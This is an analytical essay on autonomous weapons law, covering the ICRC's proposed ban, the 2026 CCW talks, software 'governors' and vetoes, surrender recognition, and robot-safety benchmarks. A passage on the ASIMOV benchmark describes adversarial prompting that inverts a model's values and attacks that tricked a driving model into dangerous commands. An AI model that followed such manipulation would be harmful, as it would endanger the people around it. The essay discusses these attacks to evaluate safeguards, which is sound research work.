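The ICRC's main legal reason for the clause is that nobody can write down in advance what makes a person a lawful target. In one of its examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. A camera would record the same theft whatever his motive, but the law still protects him from attack if he wants to sell the weapons for his own profit. If he is taking them to the enemy, he is participating directly in hostilities and soldiers may attack him while he does so.

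Recognising a soldier who is hors de combat is no easier. A wounded man may lie still, wave incoherently or crawl towards the enemy's lines for medical help. Governments also disagree on what a white flag means. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France are among those that treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. The ICRC argues that a person's status can change within seconds, after the last human decision. Whether software could ever learn to recognise surrender is a separate question.

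The law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which lawyers call denial of quarter. The ICRC holds that using weapons triggered by persons may violate this prohibition, especially in swarms. Suppose a swarm of drones whose software can't recognise wounded men attacks a platoon. The men hit in the first pass still have human outlines, so the swarm targets them again in the second. The commander could have predicted their deaths, even though nobody ordered them.

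It also worries that the weapons could spread to police, who may generally use lethal force only as a last resort. A gun that fires at whatever matches a human outline can't try anything else first. Armed groups and criminals could also obtain or modify such weapons, and the UN human rights office gave a similar warning before the November conference.

The clause would only indirectly limit use of these weapons by police and criminals. The CCW governs armed conflict, so a ban under it wouldn't directly stop a police force from using them against rioters, and criminals don't obey treaties. But if no army may develop these weapons, fewer factories will make them and fewer will reach other users. That argument would be stronger if the clause also banned production and transfer.

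The ICRC wants the ban soon because, it says, armies now use autonomous weapons mostly against objects and would have little to give up. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* cites the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before the weapons were widely used. Anti-materiel lasers remained legal, so armies gave up little useful technology. The comparison is encouraging, but few generals thought they needed to blind people, and many more may want a machine that can stop infantry.

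Some governments also have moral reasons. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 31 August meeting, Sri Lanka's delegate asked for an unconditional ban on these weapons to prevent "digital dehumanization". The Holy See went further than the ICRC and also wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons whose use can be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life. That would come close to banning any harm to civilians, and would forbid some attacks on tanks that the ICRC's clause allows.

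### The bus and the limit to objectives by nature

The second provision, a single line, restricts the use of LAWS to "military objectives by nature". The ICRC explains it with a civilian bus that an army borrows to move soldiers. The bus is a military objective only while the soldiers are using it, as is a hotel where troops sleep. If someone activates an autonomous weapon during that time and it detects the bus after the soldiers have left, it attacks a bus that has the same shape and engine but is no longer a lawful target.

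A tank's contribution to the fighting is more stable, and few civilian vehicles resemble it. The ICRC gives the example of an enemy submarine, which a weapon is unlikely to confuse with a merchant ship. It contrasts this with the utility trucks that soldiers sometimes take over. Fleeing families may be driving similar trucks.

The ICRC makes the modest and reasonable claim that this limit significantly lowers the risk. The limit won't help if the software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. It is also less useful where a protected vehicle is built like a permitted target. Some armoured ambulances have the same hull as a troop carrier, and the main visible difference may be a painted red cross, which radar can't detect.

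It would also affect some armies more than others. An armed group that moves in civilian trucks and sleeps in houses owns few things that are military by nature. Autonomous weapons would be allowed to attack a regular army's tanks and radars but very little of what the group uses. A government fighting such a group would probably call this unfair. The ICRC could answer that civilians are most likely to be in trucks and houses, and that the government may still attack the ones the group uses with weapons that a person aims.

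The ban on targeting people adds to this limit in two ways. It covers development, whereas the limit covers only use. It also prevents the limit from being read to allow the targeting of soldiers. A person is not an object, but some lawyers also count combatants as military objectives and could then argue that soldiers are military by nature.

### The case against a ban

Russia rejects any new prohibitions. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons have big advantages that can reduce harm. Russia considers human control important but thinks each state should decide how to exercise it.

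Other governments raised narrower objections. Türkiye insisted that the draft create no new legal obligations. It also said that weapons need some autonomy to finish a mission or defend themselves when the enemy jams communications. India warned against stigmatising new technology and said that states live in "different security realities". Ukraine, which is using drones on a huge scale in its war, supported the draft as a basis but asked for a balance between humanity and military necessity, and added that an instrument will work only if states are ready to accept it. All of these remarks count against a ban without exceptions, though none was aimed specifically at the ICRC's clause.

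The argument that such attacks can be lawful is stronger than campaigners sometimes admit. Defenders might switch on an autonomous gun for two minutes while enemy infantry run towards their trench across an evacuated strip of front line, two kilometres from the nearest civilian. Almost everyone the gun could hit would be a combatant, and the law allows a soldier with a machine gun to shoot them. The gun might even be more discriminate than the likely alternative, artillery. A shell can't recognise surrender either, and it kills the wounded along with everyone else.

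The ICRC's account of the law lends this some support. Attackers must choose the feasible means that will do least harm to civilians, and the ICRC says this may require a weapon with a human in control. By the same reasoning, it could sometimes require the autonomous gun, if the gun were more precise than the shells. CNA's account of the pilots who attacked their own Marines at Nasiriyah shows that keeping a human in charge does not guarantee restraint. Sari's argument that some of the legal checking must happen after activation also supports this view, because what matters then is how well the machine does the checking.

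The best reply is that a gunner decides to shell a particular place at a particular moment, knowing something about who is there, while an autonomous gun keeps selecting people for as long as it is active, including those it has already wounded. That difference is small over two minutes but very large over a night or a week, and a gun that can run for two minutes can also run for a week.

Neither side gives much evidence on the claim about precision. Russia offered none in its statement. The ICRC says technologically sophisticated wars have brought widespread devastation rather than better outcomes for civilians, but this concerns military technology in general and doesn't show how an autonomous gun would compare with artillery.

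The ICRC describes its proposals as additional to existing law and doesn't claim that every such attack is already illegal. It does say that it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat without a significant risk of violations. Its opponents are right that the law already regulates these weapons, but this doesn't answer the case for adding a ban. That case is convincing for weapons that search a wide area or stay active for hours. It is much weaker for the gun in the evacuated strip, where an absolute ban has to rest on the practical argument that outsiders can check whether an army owns a gun that selects people more easily than they can check how long it was on and who was in front of it.

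### How the drafts changed

The expert group had worked since 2024 on a "rolling text", which its Dutch chair revised after each round of talks. The ICRC cites the versions of 12 May and 18 December 2025 as containing the limit to military objectives by nature, but the December version used the looser phrase "military objects". This wording gave less protection than the ICRC's, because a lawyer could argue that a bus is a military object while it is full of soldiers. The December version also recommended the restriction rather than requiring it.

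The December version had no ban on targeting people. It prohibited attacks on civilians and the use of weapons that can't comply with the law of war. Both prohibitions restate existing law, and neither would stop an autonomous weapon from attacking able-bodied soldiers.

Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, counted over 40 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text at the start of the group's meeting in March 2026 and over 70 at the end. The ICRC told the meeting that the text should do more than repeat existing rules. The United States wanted to replace "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care", and Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

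The chair circulated a new version on 5 June and put it into the draft report of 7 July. It no longer contained the limit to military objects, and it still did not ban targeting people. In response, the ICRC proposed both of its provisions, but it urged states to accept the rest of the draft as a basis for negotiations. This was sensible if it expected to add the missing rules during those negotiations, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a single government can block an addition in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

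The text also became weaker in other ways during the last week. On 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair removed a paragraph about LAWS that can't be used lawfully. In the December version, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring such weapons. Some delegations objected to "shall" as treaty language, but the chair feared that "should" would dilute existing duties, so he left the whole paragraph for later. The ICRC's clause would have restored a ban on development, but only for weapons that target people. When the chair summarized his changes that day, he mentioned neither of the ICRC's additions.

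The group adopted its report on 4 September. The evidence that the final text also lacks both provisions is strong but indirect. The following week, Austria complained that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. Panama regretted that the text lacked elements that would protect victims of war, and Switzerland regretted the loss of elements it considered central. A search found no delegation or organisation reporting that the ICRC's ban was included, which the ICRC and the campaigners would surely have celebrated. After the November conference, the ICRC was still asking states for the ban.

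### Two more years

The Review Conference, where the CCW's members review the convention, opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), Russian objections about procedure forced the cancellation of several meetings earlier in the week, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments.

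The members gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and to recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take, which could be a binding protocol. Anews describes the instrument's subject as the application and implementation of existing humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, alongside "other possible measures". A state that dislikes the ICRC's clause could argue that a ban on using these weapons against enemy soldiers goes beyond applying existing law, and the ICRC agrees that its proposals add to that law. Supporters would have to include the ban under "other possible measures".

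In September, the United States had asked for a multi-year mandate with time to study how existing law applies, and India had asked for enough time to continue deliberating. Both got roughly what they asked for. Austria had wanted a mandate to negotiate and warned that another round of deliberation would not resolve the outstanding issues. Panama had suggested that the group meet for at most five days if it was only going to repeat the same discussions.

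The conference's Swiss president said he was "particularly pleased" with the outcome, Anews reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, although the Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Human Rights Watch called the result "pushing the can down the road", and the director of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots said the delay put civilians at risk.

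The coalition counted more than 95 countries that supported a treaty during the conference. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution that, according to the ICRC, called for negotiating an instrument. The coalition has suggested the General Assembly as another place to negotiate, because no single government can block a vote there. States similarly went outside the CCW to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997, a year after its members had settled for restrictions.

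A treaty negotiated outside the CCW, as the mine convention was, could include the ICRC's ban in full. But it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States and Russia never joined the mine convention. South Africa supports negotiations, but in September it warned against moving them out of the CCW, where states with different security interests and technological capabilities still talk to each other.

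## Prohibitions written into the weapon's software

The ICRC's clause would ban armies from developing weapons that select people as targets. Some engineers would rather let armies build such weapons and write the prohibition into the weapons' software, which would check every shot before firing.

In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues demonstrated a prototype "ethical governor" on a simulated drone, with US Army funding. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. Arkin wanted it to block attacks that break the law of war or the orders for a particular mission, and to allow lawful killing.

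### How the governor checks a shot

The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. If the governor finds a violation, it cancels the attack and reports the reason, and the drone continues its mission.

Each rule is a record containing a description for human readers, the rule's origin, a switch that turns it on or off, a label marking it as a prohibition or an obligation, and a logical formula that the program can evaluate. The formula for protecting cultural property is *TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark*, which means the prohibition applies if the drone has identified its target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Rules drawn from the law of war stay in a permanent store, and changing them takes "two-key" permission, presumably so that nobody can do it alone. Rules for a single mission go into a temporary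 store.

When the drone proposes an attack, the governor runs four checks:

1. The drone must have identified the target with enough certainty. Its perception software gives each object a class, such as combatant, and a certainty score. People set the minimum score before the mission.
2. No prohibition may apply. A single one cancels the attack.
3. At least one obligation must apply, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. If none does, the drone holds its fire even though the law would allow the attack.
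4. The expected damage must be acceptable.

For the damage check, the program starts with the most effective weapon on board and tries different release points. It estimates the building damage and casualties at each point and keeps the one with the lowest total. It then consults a table, which permits no collateral damage for targets of the lowest military importance (level 1), low damage at level 2, and high damage at level 5. If the best release point would still do too much harm, the program searches again with a less effective weapon. It cancels the attack if it runs out of weapons. Arkin's team invented the weapon figures and the table for the demonstration.

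The check on prohibitions handles missing information badly. If the drone can't identify its target, the governor stops the attack. But if a landmark next to the target is missing from the drone's data, the formula for cultural property presumably comes out false and the attack can proceed.

### Fighters at a cemetery

In one simulated scenario, the drone is patrolling a zone where it may attack when it finds enemy soldiers at a funeral. The team had set the control software to attack every identified enemy, so it proposes a strike. The governor records that the target is a group of soldiers, that the drone has identified it, that it is inside the permitted zone, and that it is near a cemetery, which counts as a cultural landmark. The rule on cultural property therefore applies, and the governor cancels the strike.

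This result is humane, but the program was given most of the information it needed. Mission planners supply the zone. The cemetery was part of the simulated map, and the team had already classified it as a cultural landmark. The drone was also simulated, so it didn't have to distinguish soldiers from other mourners in real footage. The governor only compared positions and applied logic, which computers have done reliably for decades. Arkin and his colleagues called accurate target identification a major assumption of their research.

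The rule that saved the soldiers protects places. If the family had chosen an unmarked field for the burial, none of the three prohibitions the team printed for its scenarios would have applied, because they cover cultural property, hospitals and targets outside the permitted zone. The dead man's relatives would then have depended on the damage estimate, which protects them only if the drone has detected them and determined that they are not soldiers.

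Another scenario shows that the governor isn't meant to prevent all harm to people. The drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The program searches until it finds a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings, even though the bomb may kill the people in the taxi. In the team's invented figures, this bomb damages buildings within 500 feet and endangers civilians within 2,000 feet. An apartment building 1,000 feet away would stay standing, but its residents would be within the danger radius, so their protection would depend on whether the casualty estimate counts people indoors.

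The governor's code also has a branch for surrender. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the program reclassifies the target as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. The logic is right, but it assumes the surrender is already known, and the team described no method for establishing that someone has surrendered. Neither scenario tests this branch.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever wanted the design. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers get little or no feedback after submitting such a project.

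### A veto and nothing else

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), Jai Galliott, a former Australian naval officer who studies military ethics, and Jason Scholz, a defence scientist, propose software that does much less than Arkin's. They call Arkin's approach "maximally-just" AI, because its software reasons about everything the weapon may do, and they call their own "minimally-just". In their design, people choose the target, and the software can't start an attack. The software then checks for a short list of things that rule out an attack, such as a red cross, a protected building, a person who is hors de combat or a signal of surrender. If one of these turns up unexpectedly, the weapon aborts the attack despite its orders.

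A guided bomb with this veto wouldn't count as an autonomous weapon, since a person selected its target. Several of the accidents that Galliott and Scholz want to prevent involve weapons whose targets a person selected, such as a bomb that hits a railway bridge as a passenger train arrives. But an engineer could add the same veto to an autonomous weapon, as a final check after any human decision.

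They think the veto is easier to build because it requires fewer judgments. To judge an attack near a hospital, Arkin's governor needs the importance of the target, the effects of each bomb, an estimate of the casualties and a table for weighing them, while the veto only needs to detect the red cross on the roof. They also think a program that weighs conflicting interests is more likely to introduce fatal errors of its own, and they doubt that an expendable weapon could carry the computers needed for general legal reasoning.

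Part of this is unconvincing, because the hard part of the governor was knowing that the men were soldiers and the field was a cemetery, and a veto needs the same kind of knowledge. The logic was easier, since the cemetery rule is a single line. Galliott and Scholz warn that neural networks can't match people in open environments such as roads and war zones, yet they acknowledge that the best object-recognition software consists of neural networks.

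The veto's main advantage is that wrongly blocking an attack is a tolerable error. If it mistakes a red awning for a red cross, the weapon spares a lawful target. The attacker may lose a good deal, and soldiers who needed the support may die, but the weapon hasn't attacked anyone it shouldn't have. The governor has to avoid both wrongly blocking attacks and wrongly allowing them, since it also decides which attacks to let through on the merits.

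Aborting an attack is also harder for a missile in flight than for a gun that hasn't fired, because the missile has to come down somewhere. If the designers program it to divert to a nearby field, somebody has to make sure the field is empty.

### Their answer to copied signs

One objection is that the enemy will paint red crosses on whatever it wants to protect. Galliott and Scholz first reply that this is perfidy and therefore illegal, but they accept that many fighters ignore the law, so they add two practical answers.

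False emblems may be easy to spot. An army could compare the sites that display a red cross with the Red Cross's records and investigate any that don't match. This seems workable for a hospital, which stays in one place, but it would be much harder for an ambulance that a local clinic converted from a van last week.

Their other answer is that the weapon should react only to protected things that planners did not expect, because planners deal with the expected ones during targeting, before launch. If intelligence officers know that a militia has painted a red cross on its ammunition store, a commander can decide to attack the store anyway, and the cross won't make the weapon abort. A log records the weapon's response for later review.

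This limits what the enemy can gain by painting protective signs on military targets, but it also lets the weapon's owner override the veto by claiming to have expected the sign. If the intelligence is wrong and the building is a clinic, the weapon will hit it even though the red cross is visible. The log may help investigators afterwards, but the owner controls it, as with Canning's recordings.

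Galliott and Scholz also consider enemies who damage the weapon's seeker. They reason that a humanitarian site wouldn't defend itself this way, so the veto doesn't need to protect anyone who does. That works if the attacker is alone, but if a soldier blinds the seeker with a laser while a clinic stands behind him, the clinic loses its protection because of what he did.

Galliott and Scholz also discuss small changes to a sign that fool software. In one experiment, researchers altered stop signs so that an image classifier took them all for speed limit signs. Another group tested the altered signs on detectors, which have to find a sign in a whole scene, and the detectors recognised every one. Galliott and Scholz conclude that it is hard to conceive of a trick that works from every angle and distance, though they ask for more research. They also want governments to share their code and images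 openly so that outsiders can find the weaknesses. Enemies would see the code and images too, but it would probably be worse if only enemies were looking for weaknesses.

### Why surrender is hard to recognise

Surrender, unlike a red cross, has no fixed appearance. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow of Monash University made this the basis of his case against some autonomous weapons. He grants that software may learn to identify many military targets, and he sketches a profile for enemy soldiers: a heat source the size of a human body, within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. But a machine that can find a soldier still has to determine what the soldier is doing and why.

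In Sparrow's analysis, someone who surrenders has three intentions: to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control, to signal this, and to signal it so clearly that missing it would be negligent or unreasonable. People are very good at guessing each other's intentions, and Sparrow expected machines to take decades to come close.

Surrender signals vary with the country and the kind of unit. Tank crews typically turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and stand on or beside the vehicle. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag while its crew goes out on deck. Aircraft fighting other aircraft have no widely agreed signal. Sparrow thinks software could probably learn to recognize the signals for tanks and ships, and he considers infantry in a town or jungle the hardest case.

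Some soldiers only pretend to surrender, so Sparrow argues that a weapon would have to distinguish real surrender from pretence. Otherwise soldiers could raise their hands whenever it came near and resume fighting when it left. Sparrow adds in a footnote that autonomous weapons probably can't take prisoners, so even soldiers who surrender honestly may find that nobody comes to collect them. Sparrow thinks they would be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time, and their enemies might then regard every surrender to a machine as a trick.

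Sparrow distinguishes three standards that the software might have to meet: the actual record of human soldiers, the record of soldiers who make every reasonable effort, and near perfection. He doesn't choose among them, but he doubts that machines will soon meet even the lowest.

Later writers have disputed the whole approach. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the legal duty to distinguish and overlook how armies are developing and deploying the weapons. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects that critics treat reliability as a simple measure. The objection is fair, since software that recognises surrendering tank crews nearly every time may perform very badly with infantry, and an average of the two would describe neither, but it gives no reason to trust the software with infantry.

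### Whether the argument defeats a veto

Sparrow's argument is very strong against a machine that must judge correctly, such as a governor that authorises attacks on people. It is less clear what it does to a veto that stops at any sign of surrender, whether or not the sign is sincere. Suppose an autonomous gun may shoot at soldiers but has such a veto:

| What the soldier does | A machine that must judge correctly | A veto that stops at any known sign |
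|---|---|---|
| Raises his hands and means it | Has to recognise the sign and believe it | Holds fire |
| Raises his hands and plans to shoot later | Has to detect the lie | Holds fire, and the owner's troops may pay for it |
| Lies still because he is badly wounded | Has to tell a wound from an ambush | Holds fire only if lying still is a known sign |
| Surrenders in a way the designers never saw | Has to work out what he means | Shoots him |

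The veto largely avoids the problem of feigned surrender because it blocks an attack on a man with raised hands whether or not he is sincere. If he is pretending, he may still attack and kill people, but those deaths would not result from an unlawful attack by the weapon.

Faking surrender may also gain a fighter less than it seems, because he has to keep his hands up to stop the gun from firing, and he can't fight much in that position. Sparrow makes a similar point about a weapon that attacks only people who are firing. The enemy would soon learn to stop shooting when the weapon came near, so it could suppress their fire just by staying overhead. He calls this a significant military use, but adds that the weapon would be useless for many other tasks, such as attacking troops on the move.

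A veto still misses any surrender that looks unlike the ones its designers had in mind. They could add more signs, making the gun hold fire at anyone who has no weapon within half a metre, which uses Sparrow's profile as a crude test for surrender, and at anyone lying down. The rule about lying down would protect most of the wounded, but also every soldier who lies down to take aim. Each added sign spares more people who have given up but makes the weapon less useful, and eventually the owner starts removing signs.

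The argument limits how much a commander may rely on a veto, but it doesn't rule out having one. Sparrow's distinction between a tight and a long leash helps explain this limit. A weapon on a tight leash strikes soon after launch, at targets that someone has just observed. If a ship surrenders after a torpedo is in the water, Sparrow regards the deaths as a tragedy for which the person who fired is not morally responsible. The torpedo doesn't need to recognise surrender, so a veto that caught even a third of such cases would be a pure gain.

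When a weapon searches for targets on its own, as when an unmanned submarine hunts warships over a wide area, nobody has looked at the particular target. The weapon's own software then has to detect a surrender, and if its veto catches only a third of surrenders, the weapon will attack the other surrendering ships and their crews will die. Sparrow also asks whether someone who launches such a weapon violates the ban on denying quarter. He thinks that depends on whether the ban only forbids commanders from deliberately refusing surrender or also requires them to protect the chance to surrender.

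He considered giving soldiers radio beacons that would turn their intention to surrender into a signal a weapon can read easily. But many militias could never afford beacons for all their members, and the beacons would solve the problem fully only if armies agreed to ignore every other form of surrender, in which case a soldier who had lost his beacon couldn't surrender to a machine.

### Rules in plain English

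Arkin had to translate each rule into a formula because programs of his time couldn't apply a sentence. When an interviewer asked roboticists in 2009 about building Asimov's laws into robots, they replied, "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Vision-language models take pictures and text and answer in text, so an engineer can now write a rule as a sentence and put it in the model's instructions.

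*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tests how well models apply written rules. The researchers gave models a list of rules, called a "constitution", along with a scene and an instruction, and asked whether the instruction violated the rules. They then compared the models' answers with human judgments. They called the set of test questions ASIMOV.

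The questions concern household, office and general robots, not weapons. For some, one model proposed a dangerous change to an ordinary photograph, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, an image generator made the change, and the first model then wrote safe and unsafe instructions for the new scene. Other questions came from American hospital records of injuries, or from dilemmas in science fiction. The team also ran each test in an adversary mode, in which they told the model to swap good and bad but still to obey its constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, where guessing would score about 50%:

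| Rules in the prompt | Agreement with people, normal mode | Agreement, adversary mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of automatic amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The team's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two scores in the last row. In normal mode, the best rules in the table scored only about four points higher than no rules. That comparison is rough, because without a constitution the model had to judge whether the instruction was undesirable, which is a different and vaguer question. The rules helped far more in adversary mode. A long, specific constitution leaves less to the model's own idea of what is good, so it matters less if someone has corrupted that idea.

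With 87.7% accuracy, the model gets about one question in eight wrong, and the figure doesn't separate false alarms from missed dangers.

Some of the failures in the live tests were false alarms. When a camera showed a knife and a banana, the model rejected cutting the banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also rejected cutting an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing. The researchers note that some people would agree. The model correctly rejected cutting when a person's hand was on the chopping board.

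The automatic amendments would be worrying in a weapon. A program looks for a case in which a rule gives a bad result, then rewrites the rule to allow for it. Asimov's law against injuring a human being would forbid surgery, so the program amends it to permit injuries that minimise harm. This is sensible for a hospital robot, but a weapon with the same rule would have to weigh lives against each other. Galliott and Scholz wanted a simple veto to avoid such judgements.

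Sermanet and colleagues also tested the rules as a check on another model's commands, much as Arkin had intended his governor to work. They used seven driving situations in which earlier researchers had tricked a model into giving a dangerous command, such as driving into a pedestrian. A separate model checked each command against the camera images. With no constitution or special prompting, it was right in five of the seven cases, and with several of the constitutions it was right in all seven. Seven cases is a very small sample, and the earlier researchers had no chance to adapt their attacks to the checker.

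The team left out the robots that had no camera images to check their instructions against. A robot that has only a message telling it to deliver a cake can't detect that the package is a bomb, whatever its constitution contains. Arkin's governor also depended on its inputs, since it could spare the cemetery only because it was in the data.

### Knowing a rule and acting on it

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, describes the next version of the benchmark, which tested more of what a robot needs in practice. The models tested were the leading ones of September 2025, which their makers have since replaced. Given written descriptions of a scene, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the likely injury correctly 92.3% of the time on average. When they had to recognise risks in short generated videos,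 Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy was 27% lower and GPT-5's was 40% lower. The video results are more relevant to weapons, which get their information from sensors.

Models did worst when they had to combine a written limit with a picture. The researchers might tell a model that its robot can't lift more than 20 kilograms and ask it to point to the objects the robot may lift. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of the answers broke the limit. The limit was clear and the model presumably understood it, but the picture didn't show what each object weighed. "Do not fire at a person" is just as clear, but a model applying it would still have to recognise the person.

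The models were also weak on timing. The researchers asked for the last moment when someone could have prevented the accident in a video, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were within 0.75 seconds of the human ones on average. That error may be tolerable for a kitchen robot, but a drone diving at 20 metres a second travels 15 metres in that time. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on the robot itself, generally scored lower than the large ones.

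A model may also recognise a danger and go ahead anyway. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which the most cautious software agent rejected only 10% of plainly hazardous tasks. On another benchmark, based on Asimov's laws, many agents perceived the hazard but failed to plan around it.

Newer models appear to do better, at least on some tasks. *Inspect Robots* (2026) connected six of them to a pair of robot arms and gave them four unsafe instructions, including one to mutilate a human-shaped object. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused this instruction in most trials. The paper does not list the other two, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the models that mostly refused. The object wasn't a person, so refusing was an error on the side of caution, which is acceptable in a veto. The refusals also suggest that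 a doll might stop a weapon with the same software.

Models of the same generation still cause accidents without being asked to do harm. In tests reported in *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. To prevent such accidents, the researchers added three safety gates to the robot's planning software. The planner and the gates share one safety policy, which keeps them consistent, but none of them checks for a danger that the policy omits. Sermanet and colleagues had suggested a separate, protected "safety brain" that an attacker would also have to compromise.

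Google DeepMind continued the series with ASIMOV-Agentic, a test released with its Gemini Robotics 2 models on 30 July 2026, according to *ARC* (2026). *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey, says the test covers decisions under limits on weight and reach, and whether a robot should stop or continue. It also finds that existing tests of timely safety responses don't measure the whole delay on a real robot, from the first sign of danger to when the robot stops. In a weapon, that delay would determine whether the veto came before the shot. According to *ARC*, passing ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't establish what a specific robot is authorised to do at a specific site.

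None of these experiments tested a weapon or a surrendering soldier, and none took place in a war, so their results can't be converted into an error rate for a gun. The results do weaken Sparrow's prediction that software would struggle for decades to interpret a scene in context, because a model that flags a knife above a hand but not above a banana on the same board is using context. They also show that such models make frequent mistakes in kitchens and offices, where few people are trying to deceive them.

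Robot makers supplement written rules with other safeguards. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers, in which the model reasons about safety and simpler systems handle physical dangers such as collisions. A gun could likewise have both a written rule against firing at people and blocked firing sectors. The blocked sectors would still work if the model misread the scene.

The owner can also change a written constitution very easily. Sermanet and colleagues consider this an advantage because people can read the rules and adapt them to a factory or a hospital. In a weapon, an officer who found the rule against harming people inconvenient could delete it with a text editor, unless the designers had added something like Arkin's two-key permission. Sermanet and colleagues' highest-scoring constitution runs to about 300,000 characters, the length of a short novel, so a reviewer could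 easily overlook one missing sentence.

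## People a detector misses without any trickery: the Tempe crash and later tests

A veto protects only the people the software recognises, and armies seldom publish how their software fails at this. The fullest public record of such a failure comes from Tempe, Arizona, where a car with software meant to avoid people killed a woman its sensors had been tracking for more than five seconds.

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe when a Volvo sport utility vehicle hit her at 39 mph and killed her. There was no crosswalk where she crossed, but the road was dry and lit by street lights. An experimental system installed by Uber's self-driving unit was driving the car, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents,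 used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified Herzberg from moment to moment.

### Labels and goals

The car carried radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The software combined their readings and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted where the object would go.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that this prediction depended partly on the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, and partly on a "goal" that came with the label. Vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane had the goal of continuing along it. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

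Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and handled the object as a new one. This might make sense if a new label meant that the earlier readings belonged to something else. But a single position has no direction, so after each change the software could not calculate that Herzberg was walking across the road. The timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows how often this happened:

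| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
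| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

The radar detected her when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph, so it had plenty of room to stop. Several times, including at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software kept one label long enough to use some tracking history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because vehicles and bicycles usually go there. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around her on the right. She was walking from left to right, so that would have taken the car the way she was heading.

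### Where the software expected people

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. The NTSB found that its design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Away from crosswalks, the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road even to someone it had correctly labelled a pedestrian. It might still predict a crossing from the person's speed and direction, but only if it kept the pedestrian label without interruption.

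The agency is not quite consistent about the effect of the missing crosswalk. In one passage, it says this was why the software never labelled her a pedestrian. In a later passage, it says the software could identify pedestrians but would not predict that they would jaywalk, and adds that identifying objects is difficult for any such system. The later version fits the rest of the design better, and the bicycle may have contributed to the wrong labels. On either reading, whether the software predicted that a person might step into the road depended partly on whether there was a crosswalk.

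Uber had good reason to know that pedestrians also appeared outside crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported occasionally encountering people crossing mid-block. The company trained its operators for jaywalkers but didn't prepare its software for them.

A weapon's designers could easily make this mistake. They might assume that nobody walks through a minefield or across a runway under attack, and set the software to require stronger evidence before it reports a person there. Galliott and Scholz wanted their veto to cover protected people whom the planners had not expected, but a detector that relies on where people are expected to be would be worst at finding them.

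### A second without braking

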